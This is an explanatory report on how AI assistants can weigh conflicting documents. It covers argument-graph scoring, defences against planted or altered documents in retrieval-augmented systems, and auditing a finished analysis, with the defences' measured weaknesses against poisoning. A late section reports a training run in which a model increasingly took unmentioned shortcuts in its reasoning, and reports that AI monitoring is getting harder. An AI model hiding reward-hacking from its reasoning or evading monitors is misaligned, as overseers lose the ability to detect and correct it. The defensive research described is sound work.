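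The table compares the methods on the same scores. The method in the last row treats each score as the probability that the source is right and assumes the sources are independent.

| Method | Certificate at 0.9 | Certificate at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded extension | Accepts the three "passed" documents | Accepts only the former inspector's statement |
| DF-QuAD | 0.635 | 0.59 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.77 | 0.70 |
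| Bayes' rule | 0.72 | 0.30 |

If ten outlets had copied the press release, the quadratic energy formula would give a strength of 0.98, while DF-QuAD would give 0.65. Further supporters could not raise the DF-QuAD strength above 0.65 while the former inspector's statement stays at 0.7.

### ArgLLM and ArgRAG

In Freedman and colleagues' ArgLLM system, a language model both writes and scores the arguments. Given a claim, it writes one argument for it and one against. In a deeper version, it then writes an argument for and against each of those, which makes seven in total including the claim. The model scores each argument separately, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength. The system answers "true" if the strength is above 0.5.

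Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on 1,500 true or false claims about common misconceptions, multi-step general knowledge and medicine. Its accuracy was usually close to that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the best results came when the model also chose the claim's base score. On the medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when it answered directly. Using ArgLLM with one layer of arguments, it was right 83% of the time when it chose the base score itself and 74% when the base score was a neutral 0.5.

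ArgLLM is less transparent than it looks, because the base score is the model's unexplained opinion of the answer. In one example, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. With a neutral base score it would have ended at 0.575, so the model must have given it a base score of about 0.71. Ng and colleagues also relied on a model's opinion of the claim, and gained 13 points of accuracy by having a stronger model score both the claim and the arguments.

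*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieved passages as the arguments. The language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it, and marks which passages support or contradict one another. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5, and the quadratic energy method then computes the final strengths. If all the passages are irrelevant, the model answers from what it learned in training.

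Because links between passages run both ways, the passages' strengths depend on one another, and the program updates them repeatedly until they stop changing. In the factory example, the three "passed" documents would strengthen one another and weaken the former inspector's statement, which they contradict. The claim would end with a strength of 0.93 and the inspector's statement with 0.06. A company that publishes several consistent documents would therefore benefit greatly.

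ArgRAG nevertheless did well in its own tests. On public health claims, GPT-4.1-mini was right 90% of the time using ArgRAG with ten Wikipedia passages, 84% from memory, and 67% when it read the passages and answered directly. On political claims, with passages from Reddit, the figures were 80%, 73% and 72%. Zhu and colleagues found that using the search engine's relevance scores as base scores worked less well than starting every argument at 0.5.

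### Contesting a result

A user can contest a result by changing a base score in the graph, relabeling an attack as a support, or adding an argument. The program then recomputes the answer. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, ArgLLM wrongly rejects a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user notices that the argument is fallacious and lowers its score to 0.5, and the answer changes to "true".

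In the factory example, suppose someone adds an argument, scored 0.8, that the former inspector left the job before the inspection. This argument attacks the former inspector's statement, whose strength falls from 0.7 to 0.14. The strength of the claim that the factory passed rises from 0.635 to 0.915.

Freedman and colleagues prove that in tree-shaped graphs such changes never move DF-QuAD's result in the wrong direction. Adding an argument in favour of the claim, or raising the base score of one, can't weaken the claim. An argument is in favour if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, as with the one about the former inspector's job. There is no such guarantee when someone asks a chatbot to reconsider. But under DF-QuAD a change may have no effect. If the certificate had a score of 1, the combined support would already be 1, and disputing the press release wouldn't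 affect the result. Under quadratic energy, every such change has some effect, unless a strength is already at 0 or 1.

Users can also contest the links. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives each link a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength passing along it. The base score represents how far to believe an argument, and the weight represents how relevant that argument is to the next one. Setting the weight of the article's link to zero would remove the double counting without denying that the article exists.

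Their algorithm starts from the strength a user wants and searches for weights that produce it. A reviewer can use it to quickly find the judgements that matter most. In the factory graph, the claim's strength is 35 times as sensitive to the weight on the former inspector's statement as to the weight on the article. But someone who has already chosen an answer could also use it to find weights that justify that answer, so a record of the analysis should include the original weights and the reason for each change.

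*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a website where people can do much of this by hand. Users can move a slider to change a score, press a button to add a supporting or attacking argument, or upload PDFs for the model to use. The site generates at most two layers of arguments to avoid overwhelming users.

### ArgEval

When someone corrects a score in ArgLLM or ArgRAG, the correction applies only to that case, and the model may make the same mistake in the next one. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with ArgEval, which builds one reusable graph for each possible decision.

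They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model read four sets of clinical guidelines, listed the treatments, and wrote arguments for and against each one. Each argument has a condition, such as a limit on the patient's general fitness. For a new patient, the language model only extracts the relevant facts from the patient's description. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet, and DF-QuAD scores each treatment.

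The test covered nine treatments for 360 invented patients, and the correct recommendations came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version of ArgEval matched these recommendations 88% of the time, about as often as a language model that reread the guidelines for each patient, and the worst version 44%. The quality of the first draft matters a great deal because a mistake in a reusable graph affects every patient it applies to.

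A correction spreads in the same way. The researchers took a version that matched 80% of the recommendations and examined one patient for whom it had ranked the treatments badly. They adjusted several scores for one course of radiotherapy and clarified the descriptions of two facts about surgery, and the match rate across all patients rose to 88%. This was a single demonstration by people who knew the correct answers and had deliberately picked a version with room to improve. An inspectorate using such a system for its certificates would also need to check each correction against old cases, because a change that fixes one factory's result could make another's wrong.

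### The November 2026 comparison

In November 2026, Han and colleagues compared these approaches using a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They began with 2,186 yes/no questions about the outcomes of debates, such as whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case or whether Wikipedia editors deleted an article.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one layer of arguments | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.6% |
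| Direct answer from the language model | 74.4% |
| Direct answer from a decision model | 77.0% |
| Han and colleagues' speaker-based method, two layers | 78.4% |

The speaker-based method has the language model write arguments from the point of view of each person in the debate. The method scores every argument and, separately, the argument's link to the one above it. The claim's base score comes from a decision model, which returns a score for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. A weighted version of DF-QuAD then computes the answer.

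ArgLLM's poor result is partly due to its settings, because Han and colleagues ran it with a neutral base score. With the same neutral base score, their own method scored 74.8%, hardly better than a direct answer. When they also gave each argument and its link a single score, accuracy fell to 72.4%. That is still nearly 8 points above two-layer ArgLLM, most likely because their method's arguments came from what people had actually said.

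The graph helped most when the decision model was unsure. When the model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its mistakes but introduced 33 new ones. The evidence for the formula itself, DF-QuAD, is better. Han and colleagues showed the language model the same graph, with all the scores, and asked it to judge the outcome. It was right 75.1% of the time, 3 points less than DF-QuAD.

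The fact-checking method uses the credibility ordering described above. A decision model scores the passages, and the program computes the grounded extension. The language model then receives all the passages with their scores, along with a list of the accepted ones, and writes the answer. One question was whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A CNET headline described a burn, but the article under it attributed the tear to vomiting. The article had the higher score, so it attacked the headline, and the model correctly answered "no". Given the same passages without the scores and the list, the model had answered "yes".

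The ordering often makes no difference, because with ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. Han and colleagues therefore added a filter that uses their method only if the grounded extension leaves out a passage. Otherwise, the model reads the passages and answers without the method (plain retrieval).

| Dataset and number of passages | Plain retrieval | ArgRAG | Credibility ordering, no filter | Credibility ordering, with filter |
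|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFACT, 5 | 76.9% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| CONFACT, 10 | 78.2% | 68.7% | 80.3% | 78.4% |
| AVeriTeC, 5 | 76.5% | 63.5% | 75.9% | 78.0% |
| AVeriTeC, 10 | 78.0% | 62.3% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| DeepFact-Bench, 5 | 84.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| DeepFact-Bench, 10 | 83.0% | 79.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

With the filter, the method beat plain retrieval in all six settings, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. On CONFACT, a dataset of questions with conflicting sources, the filter removed most of the gain. On the other two datasets, the method without the filter did worse than plain retrieval. A decision model that simply read the passages beat the filtered method in two of the six settings.

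ArgRAG did worse than plain retrieval throughout, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found the opposite. The newer model is probably much better at ignoring bad passages, so a formula that gives every relevant passage the same starting score now discards the model's useful judgement about them.

The method improves accuracy in a way that makes the result harder to audit. A reviewer can recompute which passages the rule accepts, but the language model still writes the final answer, which need not follow the list of accepted passages. On CONFACT with ten passages, adding the list without the scores lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.7%, and the method reached 80.3% only with both.

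### Compared with a Bayesian calculation

An argument graph needs fewer numbers than a Bayesian calculation. An analyst gives each argument one score and says what it attacks or supports, whereas Bayes' rule needs a prior and the probability of each piece of evidence under every hypothesis. But a single score leaves out information that a likelihood ratio can capture. If an analyst gives every press release from the company a credibility of 0.5, the score can't reflect that an admission of failure would be much stronger evidence than an announcement of a pass.

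Bayesian networks are also much better at handling dependence. These argument graphs have no equivalent of the concealment node, which connected the certificate and the press release through a hidden common cause. In ArgRAG, a link between two documents that agree strengthens both, which is the wrong adjustment if the same person forged them.

Only the Bayesian result can be used directly in a decision rule. The threshold of 0.9 for answering "passed" applies to probabilities, so comparing a strength of 0.635 with it would be meaningless. Testing a graph-based system on many claims with known answers could show how often claims with a strength near 0.635 are true, but the result would hold only for similar claims and the same formula.

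Argument graphs are easier to challenge than Bayesian networks. A person who knows nothing about probability can object that the former inspector had already left the job, attach the objection to the statement it undermines, and know that it won't move the answer in the wrong direction. In a Bayesian network, the same objection might need a new node and several new probabilities. However, disagreements about an argument graph's scores are harder to settle. The inspectorate could count how often failed factories display a certificate marked "passed", but it can't check whether the former inspector deserves 0.7 or 0.5 until somebody defines what the score measures.

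## Limiting the effect of planted documents

An assistant that searches the web or a shared database has no control over who writes there, so someone who wants a particular answer can add a document for it to find or alter an existing one. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured the effect on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it checked factual claims against retrieved passages. The rate at which the passages fooled the model rose from 0.4% with no altered passages to 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

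*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) lists four stages at which defenders can act: searching, reordering the results, writing the answer, and tracing a bad answer back to its source. ReliabilityRAG, PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel act between the search and the final answer. They assume that a limited number of the retrieved documents are bad and that nobody knows which.

### Separate answers and a vote

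A system can have the model read each document in a separate call, as LEAP does, so that a bad document can't affect how the model reads the others. If the model answers the question in each call and a fixed rule combines the answers, then with ten documents, each document can affect only one of the ten answers.

Suppose seven of the answers are "passed" and three are "failed". Altering one document can move at most one vote, which leaves "passed" ahead by 6 to 4. Altering two can produce a 5 to 5 tie. The answer "passed" is therefore safe against any change to one document, whatever the new text contains, but not against changes to two. In general, an answer with *a* votes, against *b* for the runner-up, is safe against *k* altered documents if

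$$a - b > 2k$$

If a system always retrieves ten documents, planting a new document can do as much damage as altering an existing one, because each planted document it retrieves takes the place of another.

The system receives the documents only after any tampering, but the same reasoning works backwards. If the count is 7 to 3 and at most one document is bad, the count without tampering would have been at least 6 to 4 for "passed". The answer can still be wrong, since seven untampered pages can repeat the same mistake.

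A system can also answer from small groups of documents, which helps when no single document contains the whole answer, but a bad document can corrupt the answer from every group it belongs to. If the ten documents form five pairs, one bad document can corrupt a fifth of the votes instead of a tenth.

Counting votes is easy for yes/no questions but much harder for longer answers, which rarely match word for word. An earlier system, RobustRAG, counts votes for keywords from the separate answers and writes its final answer from the winning keywords, which loses a lot of detail. When a small Llama model wrote short biographies from untampered documents, it scored 56 out of 100 with RobustRAG and 73 when it read all the documents in one prompt.

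### ReliabilityRAG

Those scores come from *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the vote with a search for documents that agree. The model first answers from each document separately, and the system drops any document that doesn't address the question. A second, smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the main model writes the final answer from that set alone. With 20 documents there are about a million possible sets, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

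When the largest consistent sets of documents are the same size, the system chooses the one whose documents rank higher in the search results. In one example with five documents, the largest consistent sets are documents 1, 2 and 3 and documents 1, 2 and 5, so the system chooses 1, 2 and 3. But rank matters only when sets are tied on size, so four low-ranked documents that agree would be chosen over three high-ranked ones.

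Shen and colleagues prove that if the contradiction checker is perfect and fewer than half the documents are bad, the system selects exactly the good ones. With ten documents, it could tolerate four bad ones, whereas a 7 to 3 vote is safe against only one. The limit is higher because the proof assumes that good documents never contradict each other and that bad documents always contradict good ones. These assumptions may not hold in the factory case, where an honest former inspector could be mistaken.

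A second theorem allows the checker to make mistakes, provided the mistakes are independent and at most a fifth of the documents are bad. The chance of selecting a bad document then shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows, but only if the checker also becomes more accurate. With 8 good documents, it may wrongly report a contradiction in at most about 6% of pairs, and with 40, in at most about 1%. The theorem gives no figure for small sets, so the researchers simulated them with a 5% rate of false contradictions. Bad documents almost never got through when there were fewer than about three in ten, or seven in twenty.

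For larger searches, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random pairs of documents, favoring more reliable ones, generates an answer from each pair, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. In the tests, which had no reliability scores, each document's weight was 10% lower than that of the document ranked above it. If bad documents hold a tenth of the total weight, the probability that a pair contains none is 0.9² = 0.81. Shen and colleagues calculate that the answer is then robust with at least 97.86% probability, assuming that the method always works when at least half the pairs contain no bad documents.

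A single bad document at the top of a list of 50 has almost exactly a tenth of the weight. In a test on questions about recent news, the system selected the bad document for 61% of the questions, probably because only about a quarter of the documents for these questions contained the right answer, so the bad document made up far more than a tenth of the useful material. Some of these selections were harmless, because the model can still answer correctly when a bad document is paired with a good one. Accuracy was 55%, compared with 39% without the defence and about 72% with the defence and no tampering. When the bad document was last in the list, the system selected it for only 0.8% of the questions and accuracy stayed at 72%.

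ReliabilityRAG is therefore only as good as the ranking. That may be acceptable for web search, where it is hard to get a page to the top of the results, but less so for a small company database.

### PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of documents by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The system forms all 56 possible groups of three from eight documents. It looks for the smallest ball centred on one group's embedding that contains more than half of the others, then gives the model a weighted average of the embeddings in the central group. One bad document leaves a majority of the groups clean (35 of 56), but two leave only 20, so with these settings the method can tolerate one bad document.

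PRA-RAG's certificate limits how far bad documents can move the chosen embedding, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer will stay the same. The limit is also loose. It averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, for one set of questions, and two embeddings 90 degrees apart have nothing in common. Tan and colleagues can conclude that the chosen group is clean only if they also assume that groups containing a bad document lie outside the cluster of clean groups.

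*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for outliers among individual documents. A separate language-processing model reads the question alone and then with each document, and the system measures how each document changes that model's internal state. It subtracts the change common to all the documents, finds the centre of the remaining changes, and discards the documents whose changes are furthest from it. At most half of the documents, rounded up, reach the main model.

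The method is guaranteed to let only good documents through if fewer than half are bad and the bad ones lie far enough from the good ones. An auditor can't check the second condition without already knowing which documents are bad. The researchers also assume that an attacker has no access to the separate model.

All three systems were tested on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with the small model Mistral-7B and one planted document containing a false claim:

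| System | Documents | Accuracy without the defence: no tampering, then one planted | Accuracy with the defence: no tampering, then one planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG | 10 | 56%, then 42–56% | 60%, then 57–58% |
| PRA-RAG | 8 | 61%, then 26% | 60%, then 62% |
| RAGSentinel | 10 | 71%, then 53% | 69%, then 63% |

The ranges for ReliabilityRAG depend on whether the planted document came first or last. Each team used its own search set-up and planted texts, and the figures without a defence differ too much for the table to show which system is best. The models are also small and old by current standards, and stronger ones may be harder to mislead.

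The two newer systems, PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel, gave the planted answer less often than RobustRAG, but they also gave the right answer less often. In the PRA-RAG tests with a planted document, RobustRAG was right 66% of the time and gave the planted answer 9% of the time, compared with 62% and 1% for PRA-RAG. In the RAGSentinel tests, RobustRAG was right 69% of the time and gave the planted answer 11% of the time, compared with 63% and 4% for RAGSentinel.

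RAGSentinel's accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31% when five of the ten documents were bad, which breaks its assumption of a good majority.

### Reranking by source reliability

A simpler defence is to move less reliable sources down the search results before the model reads them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed score for its type of source. These scores include 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news and 0.40 for user posts. A user post with a similarity of 0.9 gets a final score of 0.36, so it ranks below a government page with a similarity of 0.6, which gets 0.54.

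They tested this on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. Over ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The number of misleading documents in those 50 places fell only from 16 to 14. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two, probably because the new scores also pushed down honest documents from weak sources.

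The test favoured the method because every misleading document was accurately labelled, for example as "AI-generated". Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker could avoid the penalty by claiming a better source. In the factory example, a forged certificate would get the government score of 0.90, while the former inspector's statement might count as a user post and get 0.40. The reranking would then promote the forgery and could push the only opposing document out of the results.

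### A limit or a probability

The only assumption a worst-case guarantee needs about tampering is the maximum number of bad documents, so nobody has to estimate how often companies forge certificates. For a simple vote, an auditor can recount the answers to confirm that no single document decided the result. But the guarantee doesn't show that only one document is bad, and it doesn't account for a government record being harder to forge than a blog post.

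A probabilistic model needs much more information, including a tampering rate for each document under each hypothesis and any connections between the documents. But it gives the auditor a probability that the factory passed, and the auditor can change any rate that seems wrong.

The vote can be combined with probabilities by using the vote to find how many bad documents it would take to change the answer, and the probabilities to estimate how likely that many are. Suppose each of the ten documents has a 5% chance of being bad, independently of the others. The chance that two or more are bad, which could overturn a 7 to 3 vote, is about 8.6%. A unanimous vote is safe against four bad documents, and the chance of five or more is about 0.006%. But if one party controls all ten documents and has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance of a manipulated result is 5% even for the unanimous vote.

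A probability of tampering also helps to decide whether a defence is worth using. With Llama 3.1 8B on a set of web search questions, RAGSentinel raised accuracy from 60% to 71% when there was a planted document, but lowered it from 86% to 72% when there was none. If *t* is the share of questions with a planted document, the defence improves average accuracy only if

$$0.72 - 0.01t > 0.86 - 0.26t$$

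which requires *t* to be above 56%. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the corresponding figure is about 17%. The defence could still be worthwhile at lower rates if adopting an attacker's answer is much worse than making an ordinary mistake. With Llama, it reduced the share of planted answers from 32% to 5%.

### Counting origins instead of documents

In the factory example, separate answers from the four documents give 3 votes to 1 for "passed". Altering just one document could produce a 2 to 2 tie, so the margin is too small to be safe. The bigger problem, which the count doesn't show, is that one company may be behind all three "passed" documents. If so, three of the four documents are bad, and any assumption that most documents are good fails. ReliabilityRAG would select the company's three documents as the largest consistent set and discard the former inspector's statement. The model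 that writes the answer would never see that statement, so the reply might not mention the dispute.

More copies make the guarantee look stronger. If ten outlets had copied the press release, the vote would be 12 to 1, and altering five documents would not change the result. But to get that vote, the company would have needed only one false press release and one forged PDF.

A system could instead group the documents by origin, as LEAP does, and give each group one vote. The article and the press release then share a vote. The count is 2 to 1 for "passed" if the inspectorate issued the certificate, and 1 to 1 if the company forged it. Because the result depends on the certificate's origin, it agrees much better with the Bayesian network's probability of 0.52 than a 3 to 1 majority does.

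*RAGShield* (2026) states that its defence for government document systems tolerates bad sources for any one claim as long as they are fewer than half of all the sources. The defence also rejects documents without a valid cryptographic signature, though this can't stop an insider who changes a figure.

It is hard to tell which documents share an origin. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that the reports alone can't always reveal this. Suppose two reports agree on a yes/no question that started at even odds, and each source is right 70% of the time. If one report is a copy, the probability that they are right is 0.70. If they are independent, it is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. The same two texts can appear in either case, so any rule that uses only the text must give a probability that is off by at least 0.07 in one of them.

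Similar wording is a poor guide to whether reports share a source. In one of Bara's experiments, a program grouped four reports by how similar their explanations were. Changing the style of the explanations raised the average number of groups by 1.4, but increasing the true number of sources from one to four raised it by only 0.04, which could have been chance. A company could therefore defeat this kind of grouping by having its press release rewritten.

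Separate readings by one model are not independent either. Bara had a small model estimate a company's revenue up to 32 times from the same invented memo. A calculation that treated the 32 estimates as independent gave ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time, but did so only 26% of the time. If any two of *m* reports have correlation ρ, they are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + \rho\,(m-1)}$$

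independent reports. The measurements imply a correlation of about 0.81, so the 32 estimates were worth only about 1.2. Isolating the documents doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes every time.

Records of where documents came from help, but they have limits. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested several defences for a system that answers questions about building rules. In that study, the most effective defence admitted only documents on a list of known files. It could not distinguish a planted new document from a genuine new amendment, and some text from excluded documents still reached the model through summaries stored earlier. Bara writes that records can show that two documents share a source but can't rule out a hidden one, and that people gain from hiding a shared source if independent evidence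 counts for more.

Even when the origins are listed correctly, each one gets an equal vote. For the result to be safe against one bad origin, "passed" would have to lead by at least three votes. With the former inspector opposed, that would take four independent sources, and few inspections have that many. Finding a pass in the inspectorate's public register would leave the count at 2 to 1, because a genuine certificate and the register entry would share one origin. A likelihood ratio can reflect how much harder the register is to alter than a PDF, but a vote gives the company's word about itself as much weight as the inspectorate's own record.

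## Auditing a finished analysis

An analyst could answer the factory question by counting votes, scoring arguments or multiplying likelihood ratios, and in each case somebody else should be able to check the result. Suppose the analyst hands a reviewer the Bayesian network, with its documents, its arrows, its 15 numbers and its 0.52 probability that the factory passed. The reviewer can ask seven questions:

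1. Is the list of evidence complete?
2. Does each extract match the document it came from?
3. Who produced each document, and do any of them depend on one another?
4. What is each number based on?
5. Does repeating the calculation give the same answer?
6. How much does the answer change if the reviewer removes evidence or alters a number?
7. Did the recorded reasoning produce the answer?

The order matters because an early mistake makes the later checks unreliable. If the analyst misread the certificate, the reviewer could repeat the calculation correctly and get the same wrong answer.

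### Checking the inputs

The biggest gap in the factory file is the inspectorate's public register. The reviewer needs to know whether the analyst checked it and found no pass or never checked it, because a missing entry would lower the probability from 0.52 to 0.01. The record should therefore include searches that found nothing and any documents the analyst found but left out.

Next, the reviewer opens each document and checks that the extract has the right factory, date and result. This is easier if later edits don't overwrite the extracts. *GroundWork* describes a system that keeps the model's extracts in a fixed layer and the analyst's working argument in another, so a reviewer can tell the model's extraction errors from the analyst's later changes.

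One of its worked examples shows why the origin of each piece of evidence needs checking too. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer immunotherapy helps patients when doctors add it to an existing treatment. Sixteen pieces of evidence support the claim and four oppose it. Colouring the pieces by source shows that twelve of the sixteen come from four studies in mice. In the clinical trial, 27.7% of patients responded to the combination, compared with 36.0% on the existing treatment alone. None of the papers states that the results in mice carry over to patients, so the system marks that step as inferred.

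For each number, the reviewer asks whether it comes from data or from somebody's judgement. The factory network's numbers are all judgements or assumptions, and even specialists can be badly wrong when they estimate frequencies. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Kristy Martire and others compared handwriting examiners' estimates of how common certain features are with their frequency in samples. The estimates were wrong by an average of 20 percentage points. Suppose a suspect always forms a letter in a way that 5% of people do. An examiner who thinks 25% of people do will give a match on that letter a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 20.

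### Repeating the calculation

With the same inputs, the factory network always gives the same answer, which is 0.516 before rounding. If the reviewer gets a different number, either somebody made an arithmetic mistake or the record is missing an input.

When a language model supplied the inputs, the reviewer should rerun the formula on the model's stored judgements, which should reproduce the answer exactly. The reviewer should also ask the model for those judgements again. The new judgements may differ from the stored ones, and the differences show how stable they are. For both tests, the record has to include the prompts, the model's responses and the exact version of the model.

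### Removing evidence

The reviewer can then remove evidence and recalculate. LEAP does this automatically for one document at a time. In the factory network, the results are:

| Evidence removed | Probability that the factory passed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 |
| Former inspector's statement | 0.90 |
| Certificate | 0.27 |
| Press release only | 0.52 |
| News article only | 0.52 |
| Press release and article | 0.54 |
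| Certificate, press release and article | 0.11 |

Removing only the press release changes nothing, because the article was copied from it and so still shows that the company announced a pass. Removing only the article also changes nothing. A reviewer who tested only single documents might conclude that the company's announcement has no effect. To see its effect, the reviewer has to remove the press release and every copy of it at once.

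The probability rises slightly without the announcement, because a company concealing a failure is even more likely than an honest one to announce a pass.

It also makes sense to remove all the documents that one party could have produced. Without the three that may come from the company, the probability is 0.11. Without the former inspector's statement, it is 0.895 before rounding, just below the 0.9 at which the assistant would answer "passed". The dispute is essentially about whether to believe the company or the former inspector.

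Removing a document means treating it as unknown, not as absent. If the reviewer recorded in the network that no certificate exists, the probability would fall to 0.03 rather than 0.27, because a factory that passed would very probably have one.

### Changing the numbers

The network uses a 10% probability that a failing company would conceal the failure. If the reviewer changes only this number, the probability of a pass rises to 0.68 at 5% and falls to 0.35 at 20%. The 0.001 chance that the inspectorate issues a misleading certificate by mistake has almost no effect. Multiplying it by ten lowers the probability of a pass only from 0.52 to 0.51. It determined nearly the whole result when the analyst took the documents at face value, but concealment is now a far more likely explanation for a false certificate.

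The probability is sensitive to the rate of concealment, but the decision stays the same over most of that rate's range. The assistant answers "passed" when the probability is above 0.9 and "failed" when it is below 0.1. To reach either threshold by changing this rate alone, the reviewer would have to set it below about 1.2% or above about 96%. Between those values, the assistant should reply that the documents don't settle the question.

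Varying one number at a time can understate the uncertainty. Suppose the network uses 0.1 for the chance that a former inspector would make this statement about a factory that passed, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2. If both this chance and the rate of concealment can vary, the probability of a pass ranges from 0.21 to 0.81.

These tests also can't reveal a missing arrow, because it has no number to vary. The calculation that left out concealment gave 0.78, and slightly adjusting its likelihood ratios would not have revealed the omission. To find a missing arrow, the reviewer has to ask what else could have produced the same documents.

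### Records that produce the answer

The network's answer is calculated from its numbers, so anyone can work out how much changing one of them would change the answer. An ordinary assistant may write a paragraph of reasons beside its answer, but it might have given the same answer with different reasons or none. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that written reasoning is most useful when the computation uses it, for example when a model writes out a problem and a separate program solves it.

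One way to test a written explanation is to alter it and see whether the answer changes to match. In the coin-toss experiments by Li and colleagues, models' answers followed the count they had written down even when it was wrong, so the count clearly affected the answers. In the customer-retention test by Pradhan and Goley, by contrast, a model wrote that an estimate was suspicious but relied on it anyway.

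Training can make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

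In a comparable run without the accidental penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in the affected run. That run was small and did not contribute to any released model. It concerned shortcuts, but the same thing could plausibly happen when a model weighs documents. If a developer penalised an assistant whenever its reasoning mentioned relying on a press release, the assistant might learn to keep relying on press releases without mentioning them.

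Models also differ in how well they can control what appears in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet. A model with more control over its written reasoning could more easily leave out something a reviewer would want to see.

Developers commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its reasoning and reviewing its actions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Some models may also do more of their work without writing anything down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's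 Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the step-by-step reasoning of most such models. If so, a reviewer who reads all of the model's written reasoning could still miss part of what led to the answer.

A fixed formula avoids this problem only for the last step. When a model labels the factory's certificate "strong support", a reviewer can see from the formula exactly how the label affects the answer, but not why the model chose it. The reviewer can still compare the label with the certificate, which is much easier than judging whether a long explanation of the whole case is honest.

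### Whether people understand the numbers

Most research on how people interpret likelihood ratios has used laypeople in the role of jurors. Morrison and colleagues review 17 papers of this kind. Many of the experiments asked participants for their odds on a hypothesis before and after they heard the evidence. This gives an effective likelihood ratio, the one that would justify their change of mind:

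$$\text{effective likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{posterior odds}}{\text{prior odds}}$$

It was nearly always too small. When an expert presented a ratio of a million, the median effective ratio was often below ten.

Participants may also have divided ratios into two groups, small and large. In one experiment, average belief was about the same for ratios of 5 and 55, and about the same for ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450, but nobody has tested this directly. If they are right, a typical reader would treat the factory certificate's ratios of 9.4 and 45 as equivalent.

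Explaining likelihood ratios hardly helped people use them correctly. William Thompson and others showed participants a video of an expert's testimony, with or without an explanation of what the ratio meant. Participants who started from even odds gave ambiguous answers, so the researchers excluded them. Among the rest, 3.0% of those who heard the explanation changed their odds by the correct amount, compared with 0.7% of those who did not. The prosecutor's fallacy was about equally common in both groups, at 13% and 17%.

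Some of this caution is reasonable, because a juror should allow for coincidence, laboratory error and planted evidence. But by the false-positive formula, an effective ratio below ten implies at least a roughly 10% chance that the laboratory would report a match with an innocent person. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, tested whether participants' own doubts could explain their caution. They gave 541 American adults an invented sexual assault case in which the defendant had an alibi and the victim could not identify him. An expert linked him to the scene by DNA on a tap or by a shoeprint on a waxed floor, with a ratio of either 100 or a million.

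Each participant also estimated how likely a coincidence, a laboratory error or a frame-up was to incriminate an innocent man. Thompson and Newman put these estimates into a Bayesian network to calculate how far that participant should have changed their mind. Participants gave the DNA evidence about as much weight as their own estimates justified, but they gave the shoeprint evidence too little. So at least some of the apparent failure to understand DNA statistics may be sensible doubt about laboratories and police.

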